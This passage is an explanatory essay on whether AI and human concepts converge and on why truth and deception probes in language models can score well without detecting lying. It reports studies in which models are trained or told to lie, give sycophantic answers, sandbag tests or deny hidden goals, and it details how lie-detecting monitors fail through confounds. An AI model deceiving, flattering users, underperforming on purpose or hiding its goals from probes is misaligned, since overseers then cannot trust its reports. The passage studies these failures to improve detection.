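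The average error can be small even when a translation fails completely in some cases, as with the invented threat detector. If a translation of a yes-or-no concept were perfect in 99 cases out of 100 and no better than a coin toss in the other, its average error would be about 0.01 bits.

### Where the guarantee stops

Alice and Bob need to have some observations in common. Someone with a color camera could have a concept of blue that someone with a black-and-white camera lacks, and the theorems don't rule this out. Alice and Bob also need to make the same predictions about those shared observations. This requirement is more of a problem for alignment, because people want advanced AI partly to predict things they can't. The guarantee covers only the parts of the world where the AI's predictions match ours, but the tricks in the vault problem work because the AI predicts something the guards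 don't.

Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide up what they observe. For example, temperature is redundant across chunks of gas that contain billions of molecules, but not across single molecules, because the speed of one molecule provides little information about the temperature.

Sometimes no natural latent exists. Suppose each of Carol's two batches is a single flip. The flips match two times out of three, so they are correlated, but one flip is not enough to determine the bias. The bias is still a mediator and a sensible concept, but Bob could use the result of the first flip as his latent variable, and nobody can work out the bias from that.

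Finally, one variable can be a function of another even if no one can compute it. A large number determines its prime factors, but finding them can be extremely hard. Similarly, the theorems might guarantee that some function of an AI's internal state gives the human concept, without limiting how complicated that function is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. In the vault problem, finding this match is most of the work of building the direct translator.

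### What "gavagai" means

Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem raised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. In his best-known example, from 1960, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life". Whenever one of these is present the others are too, so pointing at more rabbits won't show which is meant. Quine argued that the linguist can make any of these meanings fit everything the speakers do by adjusting the rest of the translation, an example of what he called the indeterminacy of translation.

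*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares Quine's linguist with engineers who want to know what a machine's terms refer to. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) describes the indeterminacy as an identifiability problem, because the same observations are compatible with different choices of what to represent.

Natural latents solve part of this problem. If "rabbit" is a natural latent, any model that makes the same predictions and explains the same connections contains enough information to recover it. But "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" contain the same information, so the theorems don't determine which one an agent uses. The choice doesn't affect the agent's predictions, but it can affect its goals. If an AI is asked to produce as much gavagai as possible, it might have to choose between ten rabbits that live for a month and one that lives for ten years. An AI that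 counts rabbits would choose the ten, while an AI that counts rabbit stages would choose the one that lives longer, because it provides 120 rabbit-months instead of 10.

Wentworth and Lorell think people mostly avoid Quine's problem in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already narrowed down what a word could refer to. But babies and the adults who teach them both have human brains, so the babies' success could be due to the world or to that similarity.

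### The world or the minds?

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis attribute convergence mostly to similarities between minds. One of their thought experiments uses a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. Program A earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Program B earns points for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle. If both programs have to be short, A will probably develop concepts for the top and bottom halves, and B for the edge and the middle, even though both have the same grid and sensors. If there is no limit on length, A can list what to do with each pixel and needs no such concepts. The critics conclude that two minds will converge only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limitations and goals, and that a hypothesis with so many conditions has little content.

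Defenders answer that if both programs play on the same board, each has to predict the other and so has a use for the other's concepts. They also say that the environment offers a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that a narrow or weak agent uses only some of them. A highly capable, general agent would need nearly all of them, they argue, because doing without could take exponentially more computation or data. This position is coherent, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test on available systems, since a defender can blame any mismatch on a model's limitations. People did eventually work out that honeybees dance to show where food is, which suggests that very different minds can share a concept of distance, but working this out took years of deliberate study.

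Another objection is that the entropy of a gas depends on how finely you divide up its possible states, and the laws of motion don't dictate a division. This matters because the theorems assume that observers have already agreed on how to divide up what they see. Observers who interacted with the world at a very different scale might have no reason to choose our divisions. A further objection is that temperature has no single physical basis, since a gas of light particles has a temperature but contains no molecules. This doesn't threaten the theorems, because mediation and redundancy don't require temperature to be made of the same thing everywhere.

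Nearly all the data AI models learn from comes from people, including text, photographs and measurements from instruments designed around human theories. So when two models form the same concept, they may have found something any mind would find, or they may have picked up the same human habits. Either explanation is good news for someone who wants to align a model trained on human text, but only the first gives reason to expect the same concept in an AI that learns mostly from its own experiments.

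### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) as part of their evidence for convergence between AI systems. The paper suggests that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In the analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same world.

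To test this, Huh and colleagues took pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed closest to the picture and the ten other captions that a language model placed closest to the caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to share more neighbors with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Huh and colleagues argued that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find the ones that do.

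Huh and colleagues also proved that in an idealized world, certain learners would arrive at the same measure of similarity whether they learned from pictures or from words. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this result assumes every sensor records the underlying events one-to-one, so that all kinds of data have identical statistics from the start. As Huh and colleagues noted, real data isn't like this; the word "apple", for example, doesn't tell you whether the apple is red or green.

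Later tests have weakened the evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some common similarity scores rise just because models get bigger. Wider models score higher even on random noise, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The correction lowered the correlation between language ability and one widely used measure of overall geometry from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors but not on the distances between them.

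Even the agreement about neighbors turned out to be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) observed that when the pool has only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. With that pool, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbors. When the researchers expanded the pool to 15 million, the overlap fell to 0.8%, while two vision models or two language models still shared 35–62%. With more options, the vision model might choose a car in the same pose while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of the pool, the overlap between vision and language stayed steady as the pool grew. So the two kinds of model agree about broad categories but organize the details differently.

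Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models didn't continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly attribute this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, scores on a test of general knowledge correlated with neighbor overlap at 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful, detailed ones. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that any one caption captures only part of a scene, and that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. Better captions may therefore restore the trend, but they don't answer the objection about detail, because Herbst and colleagues also looked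 for ten neighbors among 1,024 items. Even then, the overlap between vision and language models was well below the level of about 0.5 that they found for models trained on the same kind of data.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence as a whole "overwhelming", though it also argues that the data must explain part of the similarity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that models may converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations without recovering reality itself. This more modest reading fits the results better. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025), cited by Koepke and colleagues, found that alignment depends on how much information two kinds of data share.

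Models seem to separate dogs from cars whatever data they learn from, and this agreement about broad categories supports a weak version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. But alignment usually depends on finer distinctions, such as whether an ambiguous remark counts as a lie. The comparisons of pictures and captions also provide little evidence about moral concepts, which have no equivalent of a photograph.

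### Are value concepts natural?

Things people care about, such as trees, friends and houses, are good candidates for natural abstractions, but people's values may be less natural. Wentworth once put the chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more. He was less sure about human values themselves, mainly because they vary so much between cultures.

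Yudkowsky's doubt about reflective concepts matters for values because much of what people value involves their own inner states, such as being happy or free from pain, or their control over their own futures. By comparison, a robot's goal of minimizing the amount of blue in the universe barely refers to the robot. Even "married" depends on who is judging. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say that two people were never married, while their friends say they were.

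In a reply to Yudkowsky about a year and a half after their original exchange, Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't apply a concept like "easy to understand" to itself as a person would. But he thought "easy for a *human* to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. The AI would then have the concept but use it quite differently than a person does. Wentworth also suggested that corrigibility might not be a reflective concept, because one could describe what a correctable system does without referring to how it thinks about itself.

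Philosophers had already debated a similar question without AI in mind. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell argued that evaluative concepts may be shapeless in non-evaluative terms. Cruel acts include hitting a dog, ignoring a lonely guest and telling someone the truth at the wrong moment. McDowell accepted that two situations can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, but he saw no reason why cruel situations must share anything you could describe without evaluative language. If they don't, someone who didn't understand why people care about cruelty could study a long list of examples and still not know how to classify the next one.

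Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples, then mostly agree about which new cases it applies to. The three argued that this would be inexplicable if the examples shared no non-evaluative pattern, because learners would have nothing to carry over to new cases. The pattern could still be too complicated for anyone to state.

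A defender of McDowell can say that learners come to see an evaluative similarity by sharing other people's concerns. This seems compatible with there being a pattern, as long as the pattern includes the people who have those concerns. Funny things may have little in common except that they amuse us. A mind without a sense of humor could still learn to recognize them, but only by modeling people who have one. It would have no reason to develop the concept if it studied only gears and gases.

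If value concepts are like this, the natural latents conditions suggest where to expect trouble. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two people's judgments of the same act. Where people agree, either judgment shows whether the act counts as cruel, so the concept is close to redundant, and an AI that predicts both people well should contain enough information to recover it. Where they disagree, as the priest and the friends do about the marriage, neither judgment determines a shared answer, and the theorems don't guarantee a translation, however accurately the AI predicts what each person would say.

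## How can a probe score well without finding the concept it is named after?

The theorems about natural latents show, at best, that a translation between two ontologies exists. To find one inside a real model, researchers usually train a probe and score it on examples it hasn't seen. Many of these probes are for truth or deception, since a lie detector for AI models that is easy to run would be very useful. But a probe can score well without finding the concept, in three ways that each need a separate check. It can learn the labeling task from its training examples, so that the model contributes little. It can read information that the model holds but doesn't use. Or it can track a confound that accompanies the label in the data.

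### A probe that does the work itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes used ELMo's vector for each word in a sentence to choose the word's part of speech from 45 tags, and were right about 97% of the time. This could mean that ELMo represents grammar, or that the probes themselves had learned which words are usually nouns.

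To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang gave the same probes a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. Knowing grammar is no help here. A probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

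| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network did almost as well on nonsense as on grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting such networks, didn't reliably help. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently than accuracy did. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer.

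*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected to how the control was designed. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. The control therefore measures only one shortcut, and a probe might use others. Later researchers have adapted the control to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will correct its answer when copied into a run where it answers directly. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control,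 by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

Control tasks can show that a probe is reading something from the model, but not that it is reading the concept it is named after. The invented threat detector from earlier would have high selectivity, because the model does represent violent words and a probe would learn them much more easily than random labels. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity shows that the representation encodes the target property.

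### Information the model does not use

A probe may also read a signal that has no effect on what the model does. Tiwari and colleagues found this in much of the truth probe they analyzed. Deleting the SAE latents that affected only the probe shifted its score by 24%, while deleting those that also affected the model's answers shifted it by 5%.

Even the latents that did affect the answers may not represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, deleting them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model had been instructed to deceive and was right only 40% of the time before the deletions, which didn't make it more accurate. Latents that favor the answer "True" would produce this pattern even if they didn't represent whether that answer was correct.

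*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports that at the last layer of vision models that count objects, a probe could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations no longer changed the model's answer. By then, the model had already used the information elsewhere or had never needed it at that position.

How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. A monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies lying, even if the model doesn't use that signal. Someone who wants to change the model's behavior, or to know which concepts it reasons with, needs a signal that the model uses. An unused signal may also be less dependable for monitoring, because further training could remove it without hurting the model's performance.

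### One probe with two names

*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that accurate concept probes often rely heavily on confounds, which are features that predict the concept without being necessary for it. It demonstrates this by comparing these probes with ones deliberately trained to detect such features. A confound is hardest to notice when it matches the label in every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a small game.

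In the game, a language model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value. The letters that stand for the two values change from prompt to prompt, so no letter always means 1.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the task prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
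| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies, where the model answers honestly, and labels each conversation with its secret bit. A colleague who wants a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same conversations and the same labels, because the last two columns agree for allies. The training algorithm would give them both the same weights, and adding more conversations with allies would not show whose name for the probe is right. The human simulator in the vault problem passes its training for the same reason.

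The names make opposite predictions about rivals. AUROC compares pairs of one positive and one negative case. With rivals, every case that is positive for truth is negative for the prescribed answer, and the reverse, so each pair that counts in favor of one name counts against the other:

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

Suppose the probe scores four conversations with rivals, giving 0.2 and 0.6 when the bit is 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 when it is 0. Of the four possible pairs with one score from each group, only one (0.6 against 0.5) has the higher score where the bit is 1. The AUROC is therefore 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. The two values sum to 1 because the labels are reversed, whatever the model is doing inside.

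Jayabahu used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs and penalizes others, to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game. The trained model lied to rivals in every test conversation. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals over three training runs. The same probe scored 0.994 when the label was the prescribed answer instead of the secret bit. Jayabahu then trained a new probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, with the secret bit as the label. It scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

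The new probe can't have worked by combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role, because no weighted sum of those two recovers the bit. But besides the better mix of labels, it had about 700 training examples instead of about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The bit also appeared in the model's instructions, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt.

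A variant of the game partly addresses the second problem. The instructions describe two queues and set the bit according to which is longer, so the model has to infer the bit. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas the bit was readable by layer 4 when the prompt stated it. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a computation. However, none of the models Jayabahu tested lied reliably about a bit they had to infer, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 comes only from the version where the prompt states the bit.

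Perfect aliasing doesn't determine which of the two things a probe will follow. Two other reward-trained models, based on Llama and Mistral, had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Truth probes trained on these models' conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on their conversations with rivals. Which of the two a probe follows can also depend on tiny changes in training. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. When tested on one version, a probe trained on that version and a probe trained on a reference version both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but their truth AUROCs on rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

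Retraining a probe for each model or prompt makes it risky to interpret a drop in its score as a change in the model. Across 14 versions of the instruction, retrained probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the single reference probe never scored below 0.875. But keeping one probe fixed isn't always better. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes trained on the stated bit to the inferred bit, they scored as low as 0.282.

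The mixed probe detected the truth best but was a poor way to change the model's behavior. When Jayabahu pushed the lying Gemma model's activations along the probe's direction in conversations where the bit was 1, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. In a model that had only been told to lie, the direction from allies alone had much more influence than the mixed one. The mixed probe solved the confounding problem, but it did not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

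### A stress test of published lie detectors

Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains why other people's probes fail. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception, plus a version of one of them adapted to chat.

An AI system based on Claude Opus 4.8 generated and refined yes-or-no questions from a small set written by people, and the researchers kept 1,486 after review. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, for a total of 8,916 responses. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from the Harry Potter books. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant,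 even if the character would sincerely believe it.

Most of the probes did reasonably well on these answers as the models gave them, with AUROCs of 0.86–0.94 on Llama. But all the true answers followed a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" and all the false ones followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther". A probe could get a perfect score by detecting the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the character's prompt and ran the probes again, some scored below chance.

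They suspected three confounds and built a set of examples for each in which the true answer has the wrong value of the confound:

- Likelihood. True answers are usually the ones a model is most likely to give. Here the conversation is a game that awards points for wrong answers, and after 16 rounds the model is nearly certain to give another.
- Persona belief. The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but it has no instruction to say so. The true answer disagrees with Nora.
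- Compliance. The model has to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama for four of the published probes, each identified by its training data, and for a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed.

| Training examples | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
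|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

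On Llama, every published probe but one scored below chance on compliance. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked every pair the wrong way round on persona belief. A probe that scores 0.032 on compliance almost always ranks the wrong answer in the correct brackets higher, so its errors are systematic. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant's prompt, so the awkwardness of giving the model words it didn't write explains little of the probe's drop from 0.901 to 0.328.

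The new probe is trained on simple facts and their negations, along with questions that the model is told to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both replies, with "Yes" labeled "honest". In these examples the true answer is neither the one the instructions call for nor the one the model is likely to give, so perfect scores on those tests are expected. The 0.976 on the characters' answers is more impressive, since the training data contained no flat-earthers or wizards.

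This probe still needs work as a lie detector. On Gemma 3, it scored 0.900 with the characters' prompts and only 0.693 on the Harry Potter wizard. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.934 with the characters' prompts. Fictional characters were the hardest on all three models. Other confounds may also remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests with scores of at least 0.99, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed a character's prompt. Something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance must be lowering its score, and nobody has identified it.

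### Does a model have one concept of truth?

Removing confounds helps only so much if the model has no single concept for the probe to find. Early evidence of a divided concept came from probes that were trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" and failed on negated ones such as "Paris is not in Spain". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts that Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this failure in 2024 with two directions, one for truth in general and one for whether a statement is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the general direction with one that reverses under negation. Adding negated statements to the training data separates them, so the apparent split between two notions of truth was partly due to a gap in the dataset.

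Other divisions are harder to dismiss. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* finds that, in small models, a single direction falls further behind a full probe as the model is tested on a larger share of facts it hasn't learned. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual questions than for reasoning problems. Just instructing the model to judge whether statements are correct changed both the directions and how well they carried over to other tasks.

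Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model contains truth directions that range from fully general to specific to one kind of statement. They collected five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, ethical conduct and facts about fictional worlds. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four.

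The probe did not work on sycophantic lies, where its AUROC was about 0.55. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, asked again after a user with an invented PhD had endorsed a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. Probes also failed on a set in which the model was told to play a dishonest person. But when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds together, it did well on all of them. They concluded that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it.

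This last step is weaker than it looks, because a probe can find a direction that works in general even if the model has no general concept. Imagine a model with two unrelated signals. One is +1 for true statements of fact, −1 for false ones, and 0 in conversations where the user wants agreement. The other is +1 when the model resists pressure to agree, −1 when it gives in, and 0 for plain statements of fact. A probe trained only on facts puts all its weight on the first signal and is at chance on sycophancy. A probe trained on both kinds of data adds the signals together and gets everything right, although nothing in the model connects them.

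Ying and colleagues consider this possibility because of their intervention results. On factual questions, pushing Llama 3.1 8B along directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. Pushing it along the general direction slightly reduced that preference. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific directions affect the output. However, the effects were small, and a test with only factual questions favors directions that come from facts.

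### Different kinds of deception

If a model represents deception in several distinct ways, a separate probe for each kind should do better than one probe for all of them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained each probe to distinguish an honest instruction from a dishonest one, and the dishonest instructions covered 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses.

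A standard probe, whose instructions mentioned only honesty and deception in general, had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative improved the average by 0.032 over the standard probe, and choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset improved it by 0.108. The biggest gain was on questions where the model knew the facts but was under pressure to misstate them. On these, a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

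The figure of 0.108 is optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the winners after seeing the results, and the best of many scores tends to be partly lucky. To check this, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, and it was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the probe for that kind was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three by chance. So matching helps, but the categories don't correspond neatly to separate features. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, among others, gave very similar scores, and most of the 16 fell into three groups.

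These probes could succeed by detecting the instruction itself rather than the intent to deceive. The training examples contain no lies. The model's reply is the same true statement under both instructions, cut off before it is complete, so the label only shows which instruction came before it. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, partly because the choice of instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the facts in the training data accounted for only 2.5%. But when Jayabahu gave models fixed replies that stated no value, so that none could be a lie, probes of this type still told the two instructions apart.

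This could also explain one of the odder errors that Natarajan and colleagues describe. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson, with instructions to protect the company's reputation, truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. If the probe was tracking compliance, it would have flagged the answer because the model had not followed its instructions.

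### Personas and the words of a denial

Another approach is based on the idea that a language model infers what sort of character is speaking and continues in that character's manner, so that honesty is a trait of the character. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had two small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character, found the directions along which the characters differed most, and trained probes using only the activations' positions along the top three.

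These probes usually transferred to unfamiliar datasets better than probes with access to all the activations, although they sometimes did worse on the data they were trained on. In a similar experiment with sycophancy, the datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters are distinct states of the model or a result of how they constructed the directions.

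In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried the method on larger models and found that it can fail easily. They used a benchmark in which a model under pressure denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knew. The original direction from the characters usually ranked Llama's honest answers as more deceptive than its lies, with an AUROC of 0.148. The deceptive characters had all lied by controlling what they disclosed, and none had lied by claiming ignorance.

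Adding characters who claim ignorance improved the score by helping to detect denials of knowledge rather than lying itself. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge. Classifying replies only by whether they denied knowledge, without using the activations, would have given an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this confound, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies with the exact words "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these, the character directions did no better than random directions.

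The researchers then built a direction based on knowledge instead. An AI assistant, Claude Opus, wrote 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can. They put the same scripted denial after each question and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. It may also be confounded, because the answerable questions read differently from the unanswerable ones. A program given only the text could identify a question's group 95% of the time, and still 86% of the time when the questions were more closely matched.

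On three of the four models, a middle-layer character direction that included the new characters transferred between the benchmark's datasets better than probes trained on a single dataset. But on Llama, a probe trained on all the other datasets together did equally well when the denials of knowledge were excluded, so variety in the examples may account for much of the advantage.

### Bad data or a divided concept?

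A probe can work on one kind of lie and fail on another because its dataset was poor or because the model represents lying with several unrelated features. Removing the dataset's confounds should help distinguish these explanations. If the dataset was at fault, a single probe trained on the corrected data should recognize kinds of lie that were absent from its training. If the model has several unrelated features, the probe should still fail on the absent kinds, even though a probe trained on them succeeds.

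Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, provide some of the clearest evidence that data is often to blame. They trained a probe on deceptive role-play in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They then split the role-play activations into 100 directions and searched for the few that worked best on sandbagging. A probe restricted to about 14 of these reached roughly 0.83, even though its weights came only from role-play examples. So role-play and sandbagging did have something in common in the model's activations, but ordinary training had put the probe's weight on other directions.

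The search needed labeled examples of sandbagging, which a developer facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each direction and guess which would generalize. Using the directions it chose closed 78% of the gap on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

In the stress test, Von Klinski and colleagues changed the published truth probe one step at a time. Reading the activations at the end of the model's turn, instead of at the last word of the statement, raised its score on the characters' answers from 0.607 to 0.898. Only adding training questions with instructions to answer wrongly fixed the compliance problem, raising the score from 0.105 to 1.000. Those questions could be about the same cities and Spanish words as the rest of the training data. If the model had no usable general signal for truth, such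 a small change would not have improved the probe so much.

More varied data seems to help too. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 families of examples. In most families, some conversations contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation, and others don't. They then tested the probes on two models with different hidden goals. Both models denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. The best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. That alone doesn't show that the probe detects lying, because many directions might separate two differently trained models, as with the sleeper agents. But a threshold fixed in advance also caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials, and in another test probes could pick out a model's real hidden goal from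 other goals. An earlier study had found probes ineffective with hidden goals. The variety of the data isn't the only possible reason for the better results, because Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a much more powerful kind of probe.

The main evidence for a divided concept comes from sycophancy. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. Probes trained on plain kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies in Llama 70B with an AUROC of 0.74 before this training and 0.62 after it. A flaw in the probes' factual training data wouldn't easily explain the drop. The chat training seems to have made the model represent sycophancy less like other kinds of lying, which would make sense if chat models learn to treat agreeing with a user as a form of politeness.

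Ying and colleagues also deleted the general truth directions and found that others remained, each accurate for one kind of truth and near chance for the rest. They interpret these as specialized truth directions, but an accidental pattern in one dataset would also predict the label there and nowhere else. A language model wrote most of the statements, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced such patterns. Testing the directions on independently written examples of the same kind of truth could distinguish the two explanations, because only a real truth direction should still work on them.

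The most informative experiment would train a probe on some kinds of lie and test it on others, with the known confounds balanced in advance. Intervening on the model would also help. If pushing it along the direction for factual lies also made it less sycophantic, that would show that factual lying and sycophancy share something the model uses, which a joint probe's high score can't show.

Some of the division may come from the human concept itself. Suppose a user tells a model to pretend to be dishonest, and the model makes a true statement. Ying and colleagues label this a lie because it violates what the user expects. Von Klinski and colleagues label a true answer honest whatever character the model is playing. Each choice is defensible for its purpose, but a probe that matches one set of labels in such cases will contradict the other.

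## How does superposition pull human labels and model features apart?

A probe can go wrong even when its training data has no confounds, because of how the model stores its features. A language model probably has many more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, which makes it harder to find one direction that fits a label.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent features as directions. If feature *i* has the direction *a*ᵢ and is present with strength *z*ᵢ, the activation vector is roughly the sum

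*h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + *z*₃*a*₃ + …

The feature "written in French" may depend on a text's letters in a complicated way and still fit this picture, as long as all French texts add the same vector to the activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes this as a natural format for neural networks, which consist mostly of linear operations. A neuron in the next layer can then pick out a feature in a single step.

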